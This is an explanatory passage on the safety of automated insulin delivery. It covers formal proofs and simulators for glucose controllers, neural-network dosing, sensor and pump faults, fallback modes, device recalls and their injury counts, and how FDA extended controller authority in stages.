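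Insulin is hard to control in this way because a dose has almost no immediate effect on glucose, so the safety layer has to work from predicted glucose. If insulin already under the skin is lowering glucose faster than the rule allows, even a dose of zero breaks the rule. The layer therefore has to start blocking insulin well before glucose gets low.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Glycemic Safety Tube*. They build the limits into the controller and prove that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL under stated conditions. The proof uses the Bergman minimal model, which describes a patient with three equations:

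dG/dt = −S × G − X × (G + G₀) + D

dX/dt = −P₂ × X + P₃ × I

dI/dt = −n × (I + I₀) + u ÷ V

G is how far the person's glucose is above or below its basal level, G₀, and I is how far the insulin in their blood is above or below its basal level, I₀. X is the effect of insulin on the body, D is glucose arriving from food, and u is the pump's infusion rate. The remaining letters are constants that describe the person's physiology.

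The controller works backward through the equations. It first converts the glucose reading into a desired insulin effect, which is zero for readings up to 125 mg/dL (the middle of the safe range) and rises to a maximum at 180 mg/dL. From that it calculates a desired level of insulin in the blood, and then the infusion rate. The actual insulin effect and blood insulin level must each stay within a set distance of their desired values, and that distance shrinks over time.

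The proof is by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. The desired insulin effect is then at its maximum, and the conditions ensure that the actual effect outweighs the largest permitted meal. Glucose must therefore be falling, so it cannot have just risen to 180. At 70 the desired effect is zero, and the conditions ensure that the body's tendency to return glucose to its basal level outweighs any remaining insulin effect.

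The guarantee holds only if the person's physiological constants lie within known bounds, glucose from food never arrives faster than a known maximum, and glucose starts within the safe range. The errors in the controller's estimates must also stay within fixed bounds, which Singh and colleagues set at three standard deviations. Normally distributed errors exceed those bounds about 0.3% of the time, or nearly once a day with a reading every five minutes.

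Six inequalities must also hold. The inequality for the lower limit requires the insulin effect to be below 0.004 per minute when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL, assuming the paper's average values and a basal glucose of 80 mg/dL. In the model, that effect takes at least 28 minutes to fall by half, so the controller has to cut insulin well before glucose gets that low. Singh and colleagues do not list the controller settings or the maximum meal rate used in their simulations, so readers can't check whether all six inequalities held.

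The model also leaves out much of what makes insulin dangerous in practice. In the model, insulin goes directly into the blood, without the delay of absorption from under the skin, and the proof does not cover sensor lag. Singh and colleagues leave both for future work. The disturbance D can only raise glucose, so the model excludes a sudden fall during exercise.

All the evidence comes from simulation. In 300 three-day runs of the three-equation model, with varied patients and meals, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time. Singh and colleagues then tried the controller on six virtual patients in a more realistic simulator with 13 equations. With three unannounced meals a day, average time in range was 93.4%. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL in any of the six, but it rose above 180 in all of them, and in three it did so even without meals. The proof remains valid for the simpler model,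 but its upper limit on glucose did not hold in the more realistic simulator.

The tests also included a PID controller with a barrier-function safety layer. It kept the first virtual patient in range 96.9% of the time and never let glucose fall below 80 mg/dL, but it allowed some high readings after meals. Its infusion rate peaked at 26 thousandths of a unit per minute, compared with 144 for the safety-tube controller. An infusion as fast as the safety-tube controller's would be riskier in a real person, whose body absorbs insulin slowly from under the skin.

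### The UVA/Padova simulator

The 13-equation model comes from the type 1 diabetes simulator developed at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) says the simulator combines virtual patients, whose metabolic characteristics vary as they do in the real population, with models of three glucose sensors' errors and two pumps' insulin delivery. A controller under test receives simulated readings and sends its doses to a simulated pump, so researchers can see what a bad dose would do without giving it to anyone.

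The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop controllers. In *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Cobelli (2022) says this substitution saves years. Human trials still follow the simulated ones. The 2008 version had 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

Hypoglycemia was much more frequent among real patients in closed-loop trials than among those virtual patients, according to *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014). This error could let dangerous controllers pass the screening the simulator was meant to provide, and the developers revised it.

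The simulator also had to include changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. For *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues gave 20 people with type 1 diabetes the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, then set out to reproduce in the simulator the differences they found.

Virtual patients have only the problems that designers put into the model, so a simulator can miss faults like the infusion-set failures and battery fault found in the pivotal trial of the 670G. Simulation is therefore better at ruling out bad controllers than at showing that a controller is safe.

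Manufacturers now use simulation to support changes to products already in use. Insulet lowered the minimum target of Omnipod 5 from 110 to 100 mg/dL in the version that FDA cleared in December 2025. The supporting evidence that Innolitics reproduces is a simulated trial, in which results at 100 met the criteria for being no worse than real-world results at 110. Any error in the simulator would affect only the results at 100, so if the virtual patients had too little hypoglycemia, the lower target would look safer than it is. But a change of 10 mg/dL to a widely used controller is a much smaller change than a new controller, and real-world data can show fairly quickly whether the simulation was right.

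### Neural-network controllers

In 2024 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia reported what Kovatchev called the first clinical trial of a "data-driven artificial pancreas", in which a trained neural network controlled insulin delivery. *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the trial's protocol, describes the network as a new implementation of the team's existing model predictive controller. The network was meant to reproduce that controller's doses with less computation.

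Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours at a hotel. Their blood glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The network needed about one-sixth of the computing, which would make it easier to run on a pump.

The trial shows that a network can imitate a tested controller closely enough to give similar results for a day, but it provides little evidence about rare errors. At one command every five minutes, the network issued about 3,600 commands in total. Even if none was dangerous, that would be compatible with a true rate of one dangerous command in 1,200, or about one every four days for each user.

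*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested a later version called AIDANET in six adults during a week of ordinary life. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, reports that 99% of the neural network's commands were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that difference changes glucose by less than 2 mg/dL. The commands did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

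The remaining 1% of commands, about three a day, matters more for safety because the 99% figure doesn't limit how large those errors could be. A cap on the dose limits their size whether the command comes from a network or a formula. In this way, manufacturers can bound learned controllers just as they bound older ones.

Caps are even more important when a network makes decisions that no earlier controller has made. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a network that detects meals and gives insulin for them. About one in six of the meals it detected had not happened. A cap has to keep a dose for a nonexistent meal survivable, but a cap low enough to do so may also be too low for a large real meal.

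Formal proof is possible for neural networks too. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network on synthetic data that imitated clinicians' decisions about dosing an antibiotic. They then verified a property of the network's inputs and outputs which implies that automated dosing never takes the patient above the safe range, however long treatment lasts.

Such a proof covers only the version of the network that was verified. The University of Virginia team plans to deploy adaptive networks that personalize insulin delivery, and a network that keeps learning may lose the proven property. The manufacturer would have to verify it again after each update or rely on limits outside the network, which stay the same when the network changes.

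## Sensor errors, fallback and recalls

Most of a controller's dose limits depend on the sensor, so if the reading is wrong, the controller can stay within all its limits and still give the wrong dose. Someone with a manual pump may distrust an odd reading and check it with a finger-prick test, or may not look at the reading at all, and in either case the error does no harm. A closed-loop system can deliver a dose based on the wrong reading within five minutes.

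### An hour of false high readings

The person in the earlier example has a target of 120 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. If their true glucose is 120 but the sensor reads 80 too high for an hour, the controller receives a reading of 200 and calculates a correction of 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6 units, when no correction is needed.

A controller without limits would give another 1.6 units at each reading. Insulin under the skin acts too slowly to lower the readings much in the meantime, so the controller could deliver about 19 units over 12 readings. That dose would in theory lower glucose by more than 900 mg/dL, and it could kill the person unless someone treated them quickly. No commercial system should work this way.

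Counting insulin on board keeps the controller from repeating the correction. After the first 1.6 units, it adds nothing because it has already given the full dose. But the person didn't need those 1.6 units, which are enough to take their glucose from 120 to 40. If the sensor error lasted, the loop would keep the reading at 120 and the person's actual glucose at 40. The low-glucose alarm would stay silent because the reading would be normal.

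Control-IQ reduces the damage further by giving only 60% of the calculated correction, at most once an hour, so the dose is 0.96 units and glucose falls toward about 72. Caps on correction size prevent absurdly large doses, but they make no difference here because the full correction of 1.6 units is an ordinary dose. Control-IQ allows up to 6 units, and a research system described in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) allows 2.

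When the sensor recovers, the controller can withhold basal insulin. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, it takes about an hour to offset the 0.96 units and just over an hour and a half to offset 1.6 units. Offsetting 19 units would take about 19 hours, which is far too long. These figures leave out any increase in basal insulin during the false readings, so a real system could do somewhat worse.

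A sensor that reads too low causes harm more slowly than one that reads too high. If it reads 80 too low, a true glucose of 180 appears as 100, and the controller reduces or stops insulin while glucose climbs. This can go on for hours before it becomes an emergency.

### Which faults a system can detect

All glucose sensors are somewhat inaccurate, and their error can drift over days of wear. A controller can reject a reading that jumps further in five minutes than glucose plausibly could. It can't detect a steady error from the readings alone, because a sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too high gives the same readings as an accurate sensor on a person whose glucose is 30 mg/dL higher. The 670G's finger-prick calibrations provided an independent check at least twice a day. Many newer sensors are calibrated at the factory, which saves the user work but removes that routine check.

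Pressure on the sensor causes false lows, typically when someone sleeps on it. The reading drops quickly and recovers after they roll over. Software can check for that pattern, but a real fall in glucose may look similar at first. The cautious response is therefore to suspend insulin, and a half-hour suspension rarely matters much.

Some drugs interfere with the sensor's chemistry. Acetaminophen, a common painkiller, raises the readings of some sensors, and hydroxyurea, which treats sickle cell disease and some cancers, raises the readings of others. The system usually can't detect the problem because the signal is steady and plausible. The main protection is a warning in the instructions. The false high in the worked example is this kind of error, which can last for hours.

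Lost communication is the easiest fault to detect, because an expected reading doesn't arrive. Handling the gap once the connection returns is harder. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), one version of Tandem's Control-IQ+ software miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap if the reading before or after it was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem phoned each affected customer and told them to turn Control-IQ+ off, so that the pump ran only the user's preset program.

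A pump can detect a blocked infusion set from the pressure that builds up behind the blockage, although this may take hours at a low basal rate. A leak doesn't build up pressure. In March 2026 Insulet began recalling Omnipod 5 pods, disposable pumps that stick to the skin, because a small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin escape inside the pod. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warned users not to rely on alarms, since the pod might not sound one.

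Omnipod 5 can detect some leaks indirectly. It issues an alert about restricted delivery if glucose stays high while the controller is giving the maximum insulin allowed. FDA notes that the alert responds to these two conditions, not to the leak itself. By the time the system issues the alert, the person may have been short of insulin for hours. Leaks also distort the controller's estimate of insulin on board. The controller counts insulin that never reached the body, so it may hold back a correction the person needs.

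Ngabonziza and colleagues propose looking for mismatches between insulin and glucose. They turn both records into images and train software to recognize meals that the user hasn't announced. They note that a faulty pump or controller can also leave a person without insulin after a meal, so a detector like this might reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Their data came from only five patients and covered only snacks.

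Software errors are hard for a system to detect because the program doing the checking may contain the error. In August 2025 Tandem began another recall of Control-IQ+, this time because pumps paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor might give an unexpected correction bolus, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. An independent supervisor, like the one in GlucOS, could catch some of these doses if it didn't share the faulty code, but it would miss any dose within its limits.

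### Stop, revert or hand over

When a fault triggers fallback mode, a device can stop delivery, revert to a preset rate or hand control to the user. The choice depends partly on what has failed, since a pump can still deliver basal insulin without its sensor but not with a broken drive mechanism.

Stopping insulin protects against an overdose but can lead to ketoacidosis if it lasts too long. It is the right response when the pump can no longer control how much insulin it delivers, but a poor one when the fault is minor or doesn't exist. The Tandem Mobi, a small pump that the user controls from a phone, monitors the current in the motor that makes it vibrate for alerts. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a software fault that made some pumps wrongly report that this motor had failed. The pumps then stopped insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. The vibration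 motor doesn't deliver insulin, so the danger came from the safety response. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025.

After about 20 minutes without sensor readings, Omnipod 5 enters a limited form of automated mode. It delivers the lower of two basal rates, the one the user has programmed and the one its controller has learned, because too much insulin is more dangerous than too little, but the system can't correct glucose that rises during the gap. The user doesn't have to do anything immediately, and full automation resumes when readings return.

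The 670G uses both a preset rate and a handover to the user. If insulin delivery has been at its minimum for two and a half hours or its maximum for four, or if sensor readings stop or look unreliable, the pump prompts the user to do a finger-prick test and switches to a "safe basal" rate for up to 90 minutes, as the 780G does. If the user hasn't resolved the problem by then, the pump runs the basal rates programmed for Manual Mode. A missed calibration can also end automatic control.

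These exits return the work to the user at a difficult time. Someone whose glucose has been high for four hours has to find out whether the sensor, the tubing or an underestimated meal is the cause. The Manual Mode rates that the pump falls back on may also be out of date, because users have little reason to review them if Auto Mode has worked well for months.

Handing control to someone who is asleep is the hardest case. Suppose a pump delivering a basal rate of 1 unit an hour stops at 2 a.m. and the wearer sleeps until 7. By the straight-line formula from the previous section, the wearer has 2 units of active insulin at 2 a.m., half a unit at 4 a.m. and none from 6 a.m., an hour before waking.

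A 2026 recall suggests the danger is real. Some Tandem Mobi pumps reported blockages that didn't exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, according to Newsroom America (2026), which relayed the FDA's announcement. The announcement doesn't include how many of the injured were asleep, but a suspension that lasts until the user responds is worse at night. A pump could restart by itself after a set time, as Medtronic pumps do after a low-glucose suspension. But if the blockage were real, restarting might deliver no insulin, or deliver the trapped insulin all at once when the tubing cleared.

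A fault that stops an insulin pump can also disable its alarm. Faulty speaker wiring in some of Tandem's t:slim X2 pumps stopped insulin delivery and, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2343-2025*, also prevented audible alerts. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* advised users to turn on phone notifications as a backup. This made the phone part of the safety system, even though many people silence their phones at night.

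### The main recalls

In a recall, a company removes a product or corrects one already in use, often with a software update. FDA assigns the most dangerous cases to class I.

In November 2019 Medtronic began recalling MiniMed 600-series pumps, which include the 670G, because the retainer ring that locks the insulin cartridge in place could break or go missing. FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* explains that a loose cartridge could leave a gap that kept the pump from pushing insulin into the body. If the user reinserted the cartridge while still connected to the tubing, a large dose could go in at once. The first notice covered 322,005 pumps in the United States, according to *Medtronic Recalls Insulin Pumps After More Than 2,000 Injuries, One Death* (Brennan, 2020). Medtronic first told users to inspect the ring, then in October 2021 offered to replace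 every pump that had the original clear ring, whether or not the ring was damaged.

FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes a 2023 fault in how the app read decimal points. If a user typed ".2" to request 0.2 units, the app read it as 2 units, and it could read ".20" as 20. The confirmation screen showed the wrong number, and the system delivered whatever the user confirmed. Insulet recalled the iPhone version twice in 2025, once because it ignored a decimal comma under some regional settings and once because it could duplicate a typed digit. The user had to approve the dose in all three cases, so human approval only partly protects against this kind of error.

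In 2024, Tandem recalled an iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7*, this caused extra Bluetooth traffic that could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down. FDA relayed advice to charge the pump before going to sleep. Tandem released a new version in March, but some users still had the problem in August, and in October the company told customers to delete and reinstall the latest version.

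Abbott's November 2025 recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors is the only one of these recalls with more than one reported death. Some sensors read too low for extended periods. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that this could lead users to make wrong decisions, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping insulin. In a closed loop, the controller would reduce the insulin itself. The notice gives instructions for people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device, but it doesn't report their injuries separately.

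Insulet announced a second pod recall in May 2026, this time for tears in the short tube that enters the skin. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* for this fault includes the Omnipod DASH and the older Omnipod Eros, neither of which doses automatically. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reported that about 7 million pods were affected and that about 60% of them had already been used or had expired.

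The table gives the latest figures in these notices. Where the notices lack a count, it uses ACP's *Insulin pumps recalled due to incorrect dosing* (2020) for the injuries in the retainer-ring recall, HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* for the number of sensors, and RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* for the number of pumps with the unexpected-bolus fault.

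| Fault and year the recall began | Devices | Reported harm | Could it harm someone dosing manually? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 600 series: retainer ring (2019) | 463,464 US pumps | 2,175 injuries, 1 death by early 2020 | Yes | FDA; ACP |
| Omnipod 5 Android app: decimal point (2023) | 28,919 | 2 injuries, no deaths | Yes | FDA |
| Tandem iPhone app: battery drain (2024) | 85,863 | 224 injuries, no deaths | Yes | FDA |
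| Control-IQ+: trend across a sensor gap (2025) | 63 | Not stated | No | FDA |
| t:slim X2: speaker wiring (2025) | Not stated | 59 injuries, no deaths | Yes | FDA |
| Control-IQ+ with Dexcom G7: unexpected bolus (2025) | 122,958 | Not stated | No | RegDataLab |
| Libre 3 sensors: false lows (2025) | About 3 million | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | Yes | FDA; HealthDay |
| Omnipod 5: leak inside the pod (2026) | Not stated | 476 serious injuries, no deaths | Yes | FDA |
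| Omnipod: torn tube at the skin (2026) | About 7 million pods | 24 serious injuries, no deaths | Yes | FDA; Fierce Biotech |
| Tandem Mobi: false blockage alarms (2026) | Not stated | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths | Yes | Newsroom America |

Only the two Control-IQ+ faults are failures of automated dosing. When FDA authorized the original Control-IQ in 2019, it warned that both kinds of problem, wrong calculations and lost communication, could still lead to incorrect dosing, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. The other eight faults could also harm someone who made every dosing decision themselves.

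Automation can reduce the harm from some delivery faults. In 2026, Medtronic recalled pumps with and without automated dosing because raising or lowering the pump relative to the infusion site changes how much insulin flows, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026*. An automated controller can respond, within its limits, when later readings show the resulting change in glucose, while a pump on a fixed program does not adjust.

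### What the injury counts can and cannot show

An injury report shows that someone was hurt while using a device, but it doesn't establish that the device caused the injury. In its retainer-ring notice, FDA acknowledges that the reported injuries and deaths may not have been directly related to the ring. Medtronic (2021) wrote that a review, which included a panel of independent medical experts, had not confirmed a direct link. Medtronic had an interest in that conclusion, and failing to confirm a link doesn't rule one out.

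People with type 1 diabetes have emergencies even when their equipment works properly. In the randomized trial of Control-IQ, 112 people used the system for 26 weeks, or 56 years of use in total, and one developed ketoacidosis. At that rate, users of the 322,005 US pumps in the first retainer-ring notice would have about 5,750 episodes a year even if every ring were intact. This estimate is rough, because a single case is compatible with rates from about one episode in 10 years of use to one in 2,200. Still, because some emergencies would happen with intact rings, 2,175 injury reports can't be blamed on the ring without examining each case.

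The reports also lack a usable denominator. Dividing 860 injuries by 3 million Libre sensors gives about one injury for every 3,500 sensors, but the two numbers may not cover the same countries or the same period. HealthDay reported that only about 60 of the more than 700 injuries known at the time, and none of the deaths, had occurred in the United States. Device counts aren't comparable either, because a person wears a pod for up to three days, a Libre 3 sensor for about two weeks and a conventional pump for years. Seven million pods therefore represent far less use than 7 million pumps.

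Injury counts depend on who reports them, when, and how they define an injury. Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries by November 14, 2025, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, and 860 less than eight weeks later. Some of the increase may be older injuries reported only after people heard about the recall. For Tandem's phone app, the FDA listed 224 injuries, while 24x7's *Tandem Diabetes Care Update Insulin Pump Battery Recall* gave 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalizations.

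Trials largely avoid these problems, because researchers know how many people used the device and for how long, and they ask everyone about emergencies. A control group shows how many emergencies would have happened anyway. But trials are tiny compared with commercial use. If people wore all 463,464 recalled MiniMed pumps at once, they would accumulate the Control-IQ trial's combined 56 years of use in about an hour. A trial also can't reveal a bad production batch or a defect in software written after it ended.

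Registries, which follow large numbers of patients in ordinary care, fall in between. Researchers can use them to compare rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis in people with and without automated delivery. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and a registry may not record whether the sensor, the tubing or the controller failed. Injury reports are better for identifying what went wrong. A few detailed complaints could reveal a missing decimal point, whatever the overall rate of injury.

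Complaints are probably least informative about the controller itself. A user can see a broken ring or a dead battery, but few would notice that one of the day's 288 automatic decisions was wrong. Someone who becomes mildly hypoglycemic after an unnecessary correction may drink some juice and assume lunch was the cause. The small number of recalls for automated dosing is encouraging, but users may never report some of these errors to the manufacturer.

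## How US regulators extended authority in stages

Complaints provide little evidence of whether a controller is ready for more authority, so FDA has extended that authority in stages. Each extension covers a named function, population or component and requires its own evidence. In 2016, FDA approved the 670G, whose controller could adjust basal insulin in people aged 14 and over using Medtronic's own sensor and pump. Manufacturers had to submit more evidence to FDA before a controller could give correction boluses, treat a six-year-old or use another company's sensor.

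### From stopping insulin to giving it

JDRF, a charity that funds research on type 1 diabetes, published a roadmap in 2009 with six steps toward full automation:

1. Stop insulin when glucose is very low.
2. Stop insulin when glucose is about to become low.
3. Also give extra insulin when glucose is too high.
4. Control basal insulin day and night while the user handles meals.
5. Control all insulin, including at meals.
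6. Add a second hormone, such as glucagon.

The roadmap starts with suspension because a pump that can only stop insulin can't cause an overdose. The MiniMed 530G, which FDA approved in September 2013, could stop insulin for up to two hours. If a false low reading triggered the full two hours, someone on 1 unit an hour would miss 2 units. Their glucose might end up 100 mg/dL higher than it should be, but they would usually have time to correct it.

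JDRF's *Accelerating development progress of artificial pancreas systems* described predictive suspension as the next level. In Medtronic's test, researchers increased the basal insulin of 71 people to push their glucose toward 65 mg/dL, with the pump set to suspend before glucose got that low. According to the summary that FDA published, the method worked as planned in 69 people, of whom 42 avoided hypoglycemia and 27 did not. Two hours after the pump stopped, average blood glucose was 102 mg/dL. The study had no control group, but the 27 failures show that stopping the pump early doesn't always prevent hypoglycemia.

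FDA departed from the roadmap by approving predictive suspension and hybrid control together, in the 670G. The 670G also worked day and night, whereas JDRF had expected the first automated systems to work overnight. In December 2019, FDA authorized Control-IQ, which added automatic correction boluses, after its randomized trial. The fifth step was still the subject of a new roadmap in 2026.

The earlier stages remained useful after more capable systems arrived. *A Clinical Guide to Advanced Diabetes Devices and Closed-Loop Systems* (Messer, Berget and Forlenza, 2019) lists both pumps that suspend insulin and hybrid closed loops as options for patients. A patient who doesn't want a machine to add insulin can still use a pump that suspends it automatically.

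### Younger users and studies after approval

FDA lowered the 670G's minimum age from 14 to 7 in 2018. In 2020 it approved the 770G, which uses the same control algorithm, for children as young as 2. The evidence from teenagers wasn't enough because small children need so little insulin. In the study of children aged 2 to 6, time in range rose from 55.7% to 63.8%, and none had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis.

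FDA was cautious about age when it authorized Control-IQ. Tandem already had interim results from children aged 6 to 12, with no severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis, but FDA limited the authorization to people aged 14 and over. The decision, reproduced by Innolitics, also included a warning against use by anyone under 6, under 55 pounds or on less than 10 units of insulin a day. In November 2023, FDA cleared a version for ages 2 and up and for people taking as little as 5 units a day.

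FDA has also required studies after authorization to answer questions that the trials could not. After ordering one for the 670G, it ordered another for Control-IQ because the trial's participants were relatively well educated and there were too few of them to compare rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis. The new study had to follow at least 1,354 users for a year, which would provide about 24 times as much use as the trial's closed-loop group had. FDA also set enrollment targets for children, people new to pumps or sensors, and people with an HbA1c above 8.5%.

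In the trial, the closed-loop group had 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketosis (raised ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis), compared with 2 in a control group half its size. FDA suspected that the difference came from reporting. Some episodes were reportable only if the participant had been in touch with a health professional, and the closed-loop group had more contact with staff. Readings from home ketone meters also support this explanation. There were 14 high readings in the closed-loop group and 15 in the control group, which is less than half as many per person with Control-IQ.

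The follow-up study had no control group. The FDA planned to compare its results with existing evidence about people who use injections or pumps without automated dosing. Those people may differ from Control-IQ users, so the study could measure the rate of emergencies much better than it could show whether automation changed it.

### From fixed systems to interchangeable parts

Premarket approval usually covers one fixed system, as it did for SEDASYS, a sedation machine that FDA approved in 2013. Changes that affect safety or effectiveness generally need a supplement to the original application. Medtronic's 780G is supplement 118 to the 670G's application, and there had been at least 125 supplements by the time FDA approved the system for type 2 diabetes and faster insulins.

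FDA's alternative was to regulate the sensor, pump and controller separately. In 2018 it created a class for integrated continuous glucose monitors (iCGMs), which can send readings to other companies' devices. The Dexcom G6 was the first. In 2019 it created a class for alternate controller enabled (ACE) pumps, which can accept commands from a separate controller, and Tandem's t:slim X2 was the first of these. Control-IQ became the first interoperable automated glycemic controller (iAGC) on December 13, 2019, and FDA wrote the iAGC class into federal regulations in March 2022.

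All three began with De Novo requests. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that US law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, whatever its risk. FDA can move it to a lower class through De Novo if special controls and the general rules for all devices together give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Manufacturers of later devices of that type can then use the 510(k) route. Tidepool Loop, a controller developed from software that patients built, joined the iAGC class this way.

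Three sensors, three pumps and three controllers could make 27 systems from only nine components. But this saves work only if each component behaves as specified, and much of the iAGC regulation is meant to ensure that it does.

### The special controls for an iAGC

The manufacturer must provide clinical data from the kinds of people and situations the controller is meant for. If the controller works with several insulins, the manufacturer must test each one or justify not doing so. FDA can also require data collection after the product goes on sale, as it did for Control-IQ.

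Communication between the devices must be secure, accurate and reliable. They must authenticate each other before connecting and must share information such as battery level, remaining insulin and error conditions. If the controller receives data outside the specified limits, it must continue to operate safely. It may use only iCGMs and ACE pumps unless FDA accepts another suitable design.

For failure handling, the manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe from when communication stops until after it resumes, even if a command or pump blockage occurs during the gap. In 2025, Tandem recalled Control-IQ+ software that miscalculated the glucose trend across a sensor gap of this kind. Mandatory testing makes such faults less likely but isn't guaranteed to find them.

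The controller must also log its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Control-IQ records its calculations every five minutes. An investigator can use a log like this to find out whether a wrong dose began with the sensor, the calculation or the pump.

Human factors testing must show that the intended users can operate the device safely. Tandem tested Control-IQ with 60 people in simulated use, after giving them the same training customers would receive. FDA also requires a training plan for users and clinicians.

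Finally, the labeling must name the compatible insulins and devices, identify anyone for whom the controller is unsafe, and give the rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis in the clinical study. It must rule out use in children except where evidence shows it is safe, so an age limit stays in place until a manufacturer has evidence for lowering it.

### Who is responsible when the parts come from different makers

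FDA requires the controller's manufacturer to have a plan that assigns responsibility for adverse event reports, complaints and investigations among the companies involved, but it doesn't dictate how they divide the work. Tandem's plan for Control-IQ covered contracts with the makers of connected devices and who would investigate each malfunction.

Suppose one company's sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high and another company's controller gives insulin in response. The controller's manufacturer has to specify how accurate a compatible sensor must be. If the sensor didn't meet that specification, its manufacturer has to fix the problem. If it did and the dose was still dangerous, the specification was too loose, and the controller's manufacturer is at fault. The logs should help distinguish these cases. The special controls don't cover compensation for injured users, which is a matter for contracts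 and the courts.

### The 2023 guidance on closed loops

The interoperable classes cover only glucose control, while FDA's 2023 guidance covers closed-loop systems in general. FDA held a workshop on the subject in 2015 but did not finish the guidance until after it had authorized several insulin delivery systems. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

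The FDA divides hazards into three categories. Patient-related hazards arise because people respond differently to a drug and one person's response can change with illness or other treatments. Device-related hazards include inaccurate sensors, delays, lost communication and cyberattacks. Use-related hazards are mistakes in how people operate and supervise the device.

A part that works well alone may not be good enough for a closed loop. A sensor can be accurate enough for a nurse who reads its display but not for a controller that acts on every reading. Two loops can also interfere with each other. If one loop gives an anesthetic to deepen unconsciousness, the drug may lower blood pressure, and a second loop may respond by giving another drug to raise it. FDA recommends that manufacturers study such interactions before anyone uses the loops together.

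Entrance criteria specify the data a device needs before it starts automatic control. SmartGuard, for example, needs five consecutive hours of insulin delivery history, at least two days of total daily doses, and valid sensor and blood glucose readings. Exit criteria cover the information the device must show the user when automatic control ends. If a drug pump stops automatic control because its sensor has come loose, FDA wants the user to see why it stopped, how much drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. Without that information, the person taking over might repeat a dose already under way.

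FDA generally expects the virtual patient in the final simulation tests to differ from the model used to design the controller. Otherwise, the test could share a wrong assumption with the design, and the controller would pass despite the error. Manufacturers should also check the virtual patient's responses against data not used to build it.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with the real device. The pump delivers its dose, instruments measure the output, and a computer calculates how a virtual patient would respond. A signal generator then feeds the result to the sensor, and the cycle repeats in real time. This can reveal problems that a purely virtual test might miss, such as a pump that starts too slowly. It also lets engineers create dangerous faults without putting a patient at risk.

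The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, how they split the data between training and testing, and why the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends discussing the design and test plan with the agency. This is a reasonable way to start a review, but it gives developers no standard to meet for a controller that keeps learning.

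### SmartGuard's clearances

In April 2025, Medtronic applied separately for clearance of the 780G pump as an ACE pump and of its SmartGuard algorithm as an iAGC, according to Repertoire's *Medtronic Advances Abbott CGM Partnership with FDA Submission of Interoperable Insulin Pump* (2025). FDA cleared SmartGuard on August 29 for people with type 1 diabetes aged 7 and over. The clearance allowed the system to work with Abbott's Instinct sensor, 24x7 reported.

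Medtronic had to show that SmartGuard was substantially equivalent to Tandem's Control-IQ, a standard that doesn't require two controllers to give the same dose. Control-IQ assumes that insulin stays active for five hours, while SmartGuard users can choose anything from two to eight. An hour after a 2-unit dose, a straight-line formula gives 1.6 units still active with a five-hour setting but only 1 unit with a two-hour setting. The next correction could differ by 0.6 units, enough to change glucose by 30 mg/dL in a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit.

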